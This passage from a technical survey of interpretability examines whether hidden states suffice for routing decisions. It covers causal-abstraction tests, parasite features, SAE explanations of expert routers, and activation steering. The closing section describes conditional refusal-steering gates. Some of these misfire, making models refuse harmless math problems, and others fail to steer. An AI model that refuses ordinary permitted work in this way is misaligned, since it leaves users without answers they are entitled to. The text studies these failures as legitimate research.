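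The gap figure depends on the oracle's error, which Zhang and Ma report inconsistently. An oracle that always runs the best solver should have the same error as that solver, but when many numbers matter they list 0.180 for the oracle and 0.149 for ridge. The six best-solver errors in the table average 0.155 instead of 0.150, which would raise the share of the gap closed to about 86%.

The inferred route stayed the same in 94.8% of comparisons where only the format changed, and changed as expected in 85.9% of those where the regime changed. F1 was 94.8 in the quarter of episodes with the largest margins and 66.3 in the quarter with the smallest. The network's preferences are therefore fairly clear. But in a smaller network with 167 million parameters, the answers shifted gradually towards lasso as fewer numbers mattered. This gradual shift fits a network that blends methods at least as well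 as one that switches between them.

### When an edit flips the route

Zhang and Ma derive a condition for changing the route by editing a hidden state. Suppose each route k has a score v_k · h, and the network takes the route with the highest score. Adding a vector δ to h selects the target route r′ if, for every other route j,

(v_r′ − v_j) · δ > v_j · h − v_r′ · h.

The left side is how much the edit raises the target's score relative to route j's, and the right side is j's lead over the target before the edit. For example, let h = (2, 1), with score vectors (1, 0) for ridge, (0, 1) for lasso and (−1, 1) for nearest neighbours. The scores are then 2, 1 and −1, so to select lasso, an edit must raise lasso's score by more than 1 relative to ridge's without lowering it by 2 or more relative to nearest neighbours'.

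| Edit δ | New hidden state | Ridge | Lasso | Nearest neighbours | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | Ridge |
| (−0.6, 0.6) | (1.4, 1.6) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | Lasso |
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | Nearest neighbours |

The larger edit puts lasso ahead of ridge, but it puts nearest neighbours ahead of both. The smaller edit has a length of about 0.85, so it changes the answer by at most about 0.85L if later computation magnifies changes by at most a factor of L. An edit can therefore change the route without disrupting everything else, provided the network has scores of this kind.

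To test this, Zhang and Ma paired episodes that had the same format but different best solvers. At the layer where probes predicted the route best, they took the part of one episode's hidden state that lies in a low-dimensional "route subspace" and substituted it for the corresponding part of the other's. They checked whether the network's answer was now closest to the intended solver's. The controls took the substituted part from a random episode, an episode with the same route as the one being edited, or an episode with the wrong route. The results are for the 306-million-parameter network.

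| Source of the copied part | Switched to the intended route | Switched to another route | Answer quality retained | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched episode | 73.8% | 9.7% | 96.7% | 0.012 |
| Random episode | 18.7% | 21.5% | 92.8% | 0.031 |
| Same route | 13.2% | 10.6% | 97.4% | 0.008 |
| Wrong route | 24.5% | 39.8% | 91.9% | 0.037 |

The matched edit was three times as likely as any control to produce the intended route, so general disruption can't explain the effect. The subspace can influence which solver the answer resembles, and the edit is stronger evidence of this than a probe could provide.

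But the error rose by only 0.012, which is puzzling because nearly three-quarters of the routes changed. A successful edit should move the network from the best solver for the episode to a worse one. The errors in the earlier table suggest that a complete switch to the other regime's solver would raise the error by between 0.026 and 0.226, or 0.132 on average. Many edits may have moved the answer just past the midpoint between two solvers' answers, changing the inferred route without making the network run a different method.

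Zhang and Ma's results by layer also show that a hidden state can still predict the route well when editing it changes the route less reliably. In the 167-million-parameter network, a probe of the residual stream had an AUC of 0.89 at layer 9 and 0.84 at layer 12. Between those layers, the share of edits that produced the intended route fell from 69.1% to 48.3%. By layer 12 the network may have already used the route to begin computing its answer, in which case the remaining record of the route would still predict the choice, but editing it would have less effect.

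An explicit router didn't divide the solvers cleanly among experts either. Zhang and Ma trained an MoE version of the 306-million-parameter design that sends each token to one expert. Its route F1 was 85.2, slightly above the ordinary network's. They labelled each expert with the solver it most often went with, and at the query position the chosen expert's label matched the solver 76.9% of the time. So even when a hidden state causes the choice of expert, that choice may not be a choice of solver.

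Zhang and Ma limit their conclusions to RouteBench. They don't claim that pretrained language models route this way, or that their own networks contain a discrete router. They also don't report a test that removes the route subspace, so the experiment shows that the subspace can redirect the answer but not that the network needs it to choose a solver.

### With a flexible enough map, any algorithm fits

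A more general objection concerns what it means for an intervention to confirm that a network implements an algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say that a network implements an algorithm when interventions on the two have matching effects. This requires a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network's state and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

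Their main example is a task with four objects, where the goal is to determine whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those answers agree. An algorithm could store the answer for each pair and then compare them. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on two inputs and swap the part of the hidden state thought to store the first answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy is how often the output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

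In the experiments that Geiger and colleagues describe, no set of individual neurons matched the stored answers, but rotating the hidden state's coordinates produced a match. Researchers therefore have to search for a map, such as a rotation, and decide how flexible it may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

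The map can succeed by acting as a lookup table. Suppose it translates each hidden state into the value of the algorithm's variable and a label for the prompt. Swapping the variable's value between two prompts gives a combination that no prompt produces naturally, so the map can assign that combination to any unused hidden state, including one that happens to make the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

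In the two-bit example, suppose a network computes a XOR b, and we want to show that it stores a along the way. We take the prompt (0, 0) and swap in the value a = 1 from the prompt (1, 0), so the algorithm now predicts an output of 1. No prompt has the combination "a = 1, label (0, 0)", so the map can send that combination to a spare vector that makes the network output 1. The test therefore succeeds whether or not the network stored a.

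The proof assumes injectivity, meaning that every prompt has its own hidden state at each layer. It also assumes that every output is reachable from each layer, that the set of inputs is countable, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers. Injectivity makes a hidden state sufficient for every decision, but it also helps make an unrestricted causal test uninformative.

Sutter and colleagues showed that networks can learn such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly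 throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the hidden state but cannot act as an arbitrary lookup table. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The objection applies less to the RouteBench experiments because they replaced a linear projection of the hidden state. In a standard MoE router, there is no need to search for the directions that affect the scores, because the weight matrix specifies them exactly.

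Linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though in 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a real variable, but more flexible maps increase the risk of finding one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same difficulty arises in choosing how flexible a probe should be.

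Testing the map on new cases helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the non-linear map on different names, it failed to generalise. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on unseen prompts. Maps did generalise in some of their other experiments, including some on untrained networks, so success on new prompts isn't proof. Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

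Geiger and colleagues accept that any claim about implementation is relative to a set of permitted maps, and they argue that this set should be chosen by whether the resulting explanation helps with prediction and generalisation. They also discuss three conditions for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition, while an intervention is meant to test the second.

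Even a perfect match under interventions may not tell us where the network stores a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree on the effects of every corresponding intervention without each variable having its own place in the network. A stricter condition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate group of the network's variables for each variable in the algorithm. To claim that a particular hidden state holds the route, we need something like this stricter condition.

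### Interventions that borrow an unrelated pathway

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine taking a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and adding a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to no later layer. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, yet an intervention can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

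Let the first entry of a hidden state be this gender neuron, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second entry controls the verb, which is plural when the entry is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their hidden states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we treat the direction (1, 1) as a single feature and copy its value from "woman" into "man", we add (1, 1) to the hidden state for "man". That state becomes (0, 0.5), so the verb turns plural.

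The intervention worked because the diagonal overlaps with both entries. The difference in gender determined how far to move along the diagonal, and the second entry then changed the verb. In normal use, nothing in the model connects the two entries. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. One of its directions distinguishes prompts, the other steers the output, and the map links them.

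They prove that an invertible linear map can create this link whenever both directions exist and the groups of prompts are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group. This is true even when the two directions are at right angles or concern unrelated properties. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had described a similar illusion, in which the direction that distinguishes prompts has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can use such a direction without being misleading, because a genuine representation may overlap with it. Part of this dispute doesn't arise for parasite features, because the discriminating direction may affect other computations in the model. The problem is that the model doesn't use it for the decision in question.

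Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in two real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained a map that made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama-3.1-8B, they studied two-digit addition, where a plausible algorithm stores whether to carry a one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They didn't find a reliable carry feature using rotations alone, but they did after adding a linear map of just two dimensions.

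### Checking for a parasite

To examine the carry feature, Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, and recorded the model's answers. The hidden states for prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. The natural hidden states all lay in a region where the answer didn't change. For a genuine feature, whether the subject of an ordinary sentence is singular or plural, the hidden states for each group of prompts lay in the region that produced that group's output.

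Sutter and colleagues also removed the plane from the hidden state. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The plane could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. They treat this as strong evidence rather than proof because backup components might have compensated for some of the loss.

A further check is to test whether the direction that separated carry from no-carry prompts can also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry variable shouldn't do. If it can produce many unrelated changes, producing the expected one is weak evidence of a real carry variable.

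Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the problem is limited. Nobody would propose that gender controls a verb's number, so finding that feature would mislead no one. Sutter and colleagues agree that a parasite is a problem only when it resembles a plausible mechanism. They also note that the carry variable might still exist in a non-linear form. Finding a parasite therefore undermines the evidence for a particular feature but doesn't show that the model lacks the variable.

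The controls in RouteBench don't rule out a parasite, which is a combination of one direction that distinguishes regimes and another that shifts the answer. Such a combination would respond to the source episode's route and could outperform all three controls. The risk is smaller if Zhang and Ma chose the subspace only for how well it predicts the route, because training a map to make interventions succeed gives it more chances to link unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a probe could still link them by coincidence.

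A useful next test would be to remove the route subspace by replacing its contents with their average over all episodes. If the network uses the subspace to choose a solver, this should lower route F1 and raise the error in several regimes, and removing random subspaces of the same size should have smaller effects. If performance hardly changes, the subspace may only offer a way to influence the answer, or the network may also encode the route elsewhere. Removing the subspace at several layers and positions at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

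## What the assumption does to feature explanations and steering

Explanations of a model's behaviour usually name a few features instead of a whole hidden state. For example, someone might attribute a refusal to a feature for violence, or the choice of an expert to a feature for medical terms. This assumes that the named features are sufficient for the output, which is a stronger assumption than that the whole hidden state is sufficient. Steering relies on a related assumption, that editing one hidden state changes the information the rest of the network uses.

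### Explaining why a router chose an expert

An MoE router is a good place to test feature explanations because we already know what causes each choice, which is the vector the router reads multiplied by a known matrix. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how much of that choice SAE features can predict. Their main model was gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts for each token. Their SAE had 131,072 features, with about 128 of them active at a time. For each expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the active features whether the router would pick it.

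They scored the classifiers by macro-F1. An expert's F1 combines the share of predicted selections that were right with the share of actual selections that the classifier found, and macro-F1 averages this over the experts. At layer 12 the features reached 0.730, while a lookup table based on the current token reached 0.296. Keeping the 128 largest entries of the hidden state instead of 128 features gave 0.586. Lasy and colleagues then kept only some of each token's active features:

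| What the classifiers read | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 0.296 | 0.369 |
| 1 active feature | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| 8 active features | 0.267 | 0.617 |
| 32 active features | 0.632 | 0.749 |
| All 128 active features | 0.730 | 0.789 |

Low scores are hard to interpret because always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22 if the experts were selected equally often. Still, predictions from eight features at layer 12 scored lower than predictions from the token alone, so a short list of features leaves out much of what determines the route.

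Even with 128 features, the classifiers score well below perfect, for at least three reasons. The SAE reads the residual stream before the layer's attention step, but the router reads it after attention has added information from other positions. The SAE also does not reproduce 13.7% of the variance in the hidden states at layer 12. Finally, each classifier handles one expert at a time, although an expert's selection depends on how its score compares with the others.

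The loss in the SAE seems to matter most at layer 16. Its unexplained variance was highest there, at 19.1%, and macro-F1 fell to 0.439. The 128 largest entries of the same hidden states gave a macro-F1 of 0.559, so the states contained information about the route that the features had lost or made harder to use.

### Many unrelated features for each expert

To turn predictions into explanations, Lasy and colleagues first ranked the features by their effect on each expert's margin, which is its score minus the score it has to beat. Suppose the router picks two experts, and expert A scores 1.2 while the others score 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4. Expert A has to beat the second-highest of the other scores, 0.9, so its margin is 0.3. Removing a feature that contributes 0.5 to that margin would leave −0.2, and the router would drop expert A. They estimated these contributions from gradients, ignoring the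 SAE's errors and the possibility that removing a feature changes which score the expert has to beat.

They kept the top 45 features for each expert and collected passages where each feature was active, some in which the router picked the expert and some in which it didn't. A language model wrote a description of the expert from these passages, and a second language model used the description to judge which new passages involved the expert. The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for lists of the tokens that most often went to the expert. Always predicting "yes" would have scored 0.26, since 15 of every 100 test passages involved the expert, so the token lists were only slightly better than that. Descriptions written from whole passages without an SAE scored 0.42, which suggests the features contributed a modest part of the improvement.

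Each expert's features were usually about different things. Lasy and colleagues sorted feature descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's top 20 features fell into. The average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. An expert with a single narrow subject would have scored 1, and features assigned at random would have averaged 16.6. The counts depend on how finely the groups divide meanings, since even a purely medical expert could span several groups, but they are closer to the random figure than to 1. One expert at layer 12, for example, responded to words about bruises, technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

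The full vector at the router determines the route, so a feature explanation such as "the router chose this expert because the text mentioned a bruise" names only one of many contributions. The same feature can be active on another token that goes to a different expert. Listing more features makes an explanation more accurate but harder to read. Going from 25 to 45 features raised the explanation score by only about 0.03 and added about 90 tokens to each description. The decision audit showed the same trade-off between brevity and completeness, since its information gap shrank as the controller received more features.

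### One hidden state, several dictionaries

Whether a feature is necessary for an output can also depend on which SAE produced it, even when the network and hidden state are the same. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 2), the model's score for the token "dog" is the sum of the two entries, and the next-best token scores 1. One SAE decomposes the state into 2 × (1, 1), so removing that feature lowers the score for "dog" from 4 to 0, below the other token's score. Another SAE decomposes it into 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1), so removing either feature leaves "dog" with a score of 2, which is still the highest.

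In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in real SAEs. They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, because these are the easiest to match across SAEs. Their data covered 3.9 million features in six models. To test a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state and measured the change in the model's score for the word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, removing these features lowered the score significantly more than removing comparable features of other kinds.

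They then checked whether other features made up for the loss. They read a prediction directly from the edited hidden state and counted a word as recovered if its rank was no worse than about twice its original rank. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, words recovered in 96–98% of cases. With those from GemmaScope, the recovery rate was 62–71% in two models and 91% in a third.

The paper's abstract describes this contrast as holding on the same base model, but its experiments used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. A better comparison is within Gemma-3-1B, where words recovered in 91% of cases with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK, a third kind of SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, the rates were almost the same, at 71% and 68%.

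The rule that decides which features are active doesn't seem to explain the differences. Across 627 matched words in the two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than removing GemmaScope features, which use a rule called JumpReLU. But when Cho and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in this rule, in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, removing the JumpReLU features did more damage than removing the TopK ones. They suspect other parts of the training setup, including the data and dictionary size, and advise repeating removal tests whenever the SAE changes. That advice would apply to a controller like Control Reinforcement Learning's, which picks its edits from a fixed dictionary.

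### Choosing which layer to explain

Before listing features, a researcher has to decide which layer to take them from. Sufficiency doesn't settle this, because the state at any layer determines the model's next-token probabilities. Researchers usually pick one layer in advance, but a feature can be strong at different depths for different tokens.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RouteSAE, which uses a router to pick a layer for each token. The router adds up the token's hidden states from the model's middle layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to score each layer. RouteSAE then passes the hidden state from the highest-scoring layer to a shared SAE. Shi, Li and colleagues report that RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features than baseline SAEs in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token.

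The router's input is a sum over layers, which loses information. Suppose a feature has strength 3 at layer 4 and strength 1 at layer 8 for one token, and the reverse for another. The feature's strengths add up to 4 for both tokens, so unless the sums differ in some other way, the router has to pick the same layer for both. The router and the SAE are also trained together to reduce reconstruction error, not to find the layer where a feature is strongest, so the router can do well by always picking whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

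This happened when Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained RouteSAE for comparison in *ScopeSAE*. The router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, and RouteSAE found 2,784 interpretable features, slightly fewer than the 2,916 found by an ordinary SAE at a fixed layer. Shi and colleagues had counted more than 4,000 for RouteSAE and more than 3,000 for the same kind of fixed-layer SAE. Zeng, Fu and colleagues designed a rival method, but their replication used the same model and text collection as Shi and colleagues.

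ScopeSAE instead asks which layer matters most for predicting a target token, normally the token that actually comes next. If J is the log-probability that the model gives to the target and h_l is the token's hidden state at layer l, the layer's score is

s_l = (gradient of J with respect to h_l) · h_l.

This score estimates how much J would fall if h_l were replaced with zeros. The system rescales the scores across layers, picks the layer with the highest score, and trains an SAE on the chosen hidden states. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it chose each of the nine candidate layers for between 8% and 18% of tokens.

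Which layer appears most important depends heavily on how one measures importance. When Zeng and colleagues replaced each layer's hidden state with zeros, instead of estimating the effect from a gradient, the earliest candidate layer ranked as most important for every token. Deleting an early state disrupts everything computed from it. When they removed only what each layer had added, the most important layer again varied between tokens. A claim that a certain layer determined an output is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the intervention used.

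### A layer choice that uses the next token

The hidden states at a position depend only on the text so far, while ScopeSAE's score also depends on the next token. Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is". If the next token is "Paris", layer 9 might have the highest score, and if it is "a", layer 4 might. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so they are not sufficient for the choice of layer.

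Replacing a hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes the model's predictions slightly worse, because the reconstruction discards some information. With ScopeSAE, the model's average loss instead fell by 0.197 nats per token. One explanation is that the choice of layer leaks information about the right answer. A choice among nine layers can carry up to 2.2 nats, more than ten times the improvement.

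The method could leak the true next token through its choice of layer. The reconstructions enlarged the hidden state's component along the gradient by a median of 28%. If a layer's score is 0.5, enlarging that component by 28% raises the target's log-probability by 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, to a first approximation. Picking the layer with the highest score for the true next token could therefore pick the layer where the reconstruction helps that token most.

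Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with the model's own most probable token as the target, so the true next token did not affect the choice. The table shows the change in loss separately for tokens the original model predicted correctly and tokens it got wrong.

| Target used to choose the layer | All tokens | Model's top guess right | Model's top guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
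| True next token | −0.197 | −0.438 | +0.144 |
| Model's own top guess | −0.206 | −0.469 | +0.167 |

The improvement didn't depend on using the true next token. A small leak from that token would appear where the model's guess was wrong, because the two targets differ only there. On those tokens, the loss was 0.023 lower with the true token. But the two runs also differed by 0.031 where the guess was right and the targets were identical, so retraining the SAE could easily account for the 0.023 difference.

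The results suggest a simpler explanation, that the reconstruction makes the model more confident in the guess it was already going to make. This helps when the guess is right and hurts when it is wrong. One could test this by multiplying all the original model's token scores by a constant slightly above one, which sharpens its probabilities, and measuring how much of the reconstruction's improvement remains over this sharpened model.

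Choosing the layer did not produce the effect by itself. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately on each layer, the loss rose by 0.081. The improvement also disappeared when they adjusted ScopeSAE's decoder to keep the model's output probabilities close to the original ones. Before that adjustment, the output probabilities were further from the original model's than with an ordinary SAE (a divergence of 495, against 109). This is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain what the original model did, because the features describe a slightly different model that predicts better.

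Even with the model's own guess as the target, ScopeSAE can pick a layer only after the model has finished running. That is acceptable for explaining an output afterwards, but a router that has to act partway through the network doesn't have the guess yet, and the hidden state it reads may not be enough to predict that guess.

### What a steered model computes from

Researchers usually judge the success of steering by the output, but an edit can produce the intended output in two ways. It can change a value that later steps use, or it can push the model towards one answer regardless of what those steps would have computed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a task that distinguishes the two.

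The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has a visible coordinate with four possible values and a hidden coordinate with two. The visible coordinate depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden one also depends on their order. The researchers then edited the model's hidden state at the token where it had written the hidden coordinate, making it encode the opposite value while leaving the written token unchanged.

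Suppose the hidden coordinate was 1 and the edit changes it to 0. Some moves keep the coordinate and others flip it, which gives different predictions for the next value:

| Next move | Computed from the original value | Computed from the edited value | Edit only favours the answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips the coordinate | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first kind of move can't distinguish an edit that changes the stored value from one that favours an answer, but the second kind can.

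The model computed from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for the same kind of edit in a random direction. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and swapped the move, the prediction usually changed to match the new move. They also copied in the hidden state from another sequence that had a different next value. Under the first set of rules, the prediction matched the current move in 80% of cases and the other sequence's continuation in 20%. Results were similar or stronger in a Mistral model.

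This is good evidence that one hidden state can hold a value that later computation uses, even though attention could still read the unedited tokens earlier in the text. But training had taught the model to write the value at a known position, whereas most steering targets, such as honesty or willingness to refuse, have no designated position and no known rule for what should happen next.

### Steering far beyond the natural range

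Shih and colleagues also tested Function Vectors, a common steering method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. On the state-tracking task, a Function Vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. Yet at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the direct edit used. The similar success rates therefore didn't mean that the two edits changed the same stored value.

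They then tested two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. In a shuffled version the examples had the wrong answers, so the model could no longer learn the task from them. They ran the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by editing the hidden state at the last position in one layer. The table gives the resulting gain as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's hidden state at that layer and every later one.

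| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the hidden state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its usual size, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled hidden states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The vector worked well, but the hidden state the model produces on the correct prompt had almost no effect. That state was therefore not causally sufficient for the task, probably because later layers still read the incorrect examples at earlier positions.

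The direction of the vector mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length did little or made things worse. In Qwen, three of them worked at least as well as the vector made for the task, although a random one was much weaker. The task-specific effect disappeared when the researchers subtracted the vector again a few layers later. A successful edit at some layer therefore doesn't show that the model normally stores the task there. The edit may work through a route that the model doesn't otherwise use for the task, as edits to parasite features do.

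These results come from one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often steering works this way. They still show why researchers should report the size of an edit alongside its success, since an edit dozens of times larger than any natural change is weak evidence about what the natural hidden state does.

### Gates that decide when to steer

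Steering every response is often undesirable. For example, a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests will also make it refuse harmless ones. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method that adds a gate that uses a hidden state to determine whether to apply the vector. The gate is a router in this report's sense, and it works only if the hidden state is sufficient for that decision.

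CAST uses a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector v, which produces refusals. The edited hidden state is

h′ = h + f · α · v,

where α sets the strength and f is either 1 or 0. To find f, the gate projects h onto c and calculates the cosine similarity between h and this projection. It sets f to 1 if the similarity is above a threshold, or below it in layers where that works better. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate turns steering on.

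The gate thus reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a single similarity score, and treats all hidden states with the same score alike. In this basic formula, h = (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, although its component along c points the opposite way. If one of these states came from a harmful request and the other from a harmless one, no threshold on the score could separate them, even though the states themselves are easy to tell apart.

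Such a mix-up has occurred with mathematics problems. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that models steered with CAST scored 0% on the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of these problems fell on the same side of the threshold as harmful requests, so the gate turned steering on and the model refused to answer. The hidden states probably contained enough information to tell algebra from a harmful request.

 

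A more likely cause is how the gate was built. Lee and colleagues derived the condition vector by comparing harmful prompts with general instructions from the Alpaca collection. A threshold that separates those two groups may put a third group on either side. *AlphaSteer* shows that a gate can look reliable on the prompts used to tune it and fail completely on others.

The gate can also fail by staying closed. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that in Gemma 2 2B the gate often prevented steering, so toxicity fell only slightly. Increasing the strength α can't fix this, because the edit is zero whenever f is 0. The gate did better in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper suggests this is because larger models give the gate more information.

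Timing is also a problem. Lee and colleagues describe a gate that can respond to the prompt or to text the model has generated. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which tested CAST with the official code, reports that the implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. If a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful response, the condition is not checked again. The hidden states from the prompt may be sufficient for classifying it but not for deciding how to steer the whole response.

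*GAPS* (2026) replaces the single gate with separate gates for each entry of the hidden state. The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only the entries that differ between examples of the wanted and unwanted behaviour. The second allows steering of a remaining entry only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour. Suppose an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. The second gate then allows steering when the entry's value is 1.4 but not when it is 0.6.

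This lets the system steer some entries but not others, and change its decision as the response develops. But each gate still evaluates one entry at a time. The fixed gate would therefore discard two entries that indicate the unwanted behaviour only in combination, as a and b do when the behaviour depends on a XOR b. A gate that read both entries together could make the right decision from the same hidden state.
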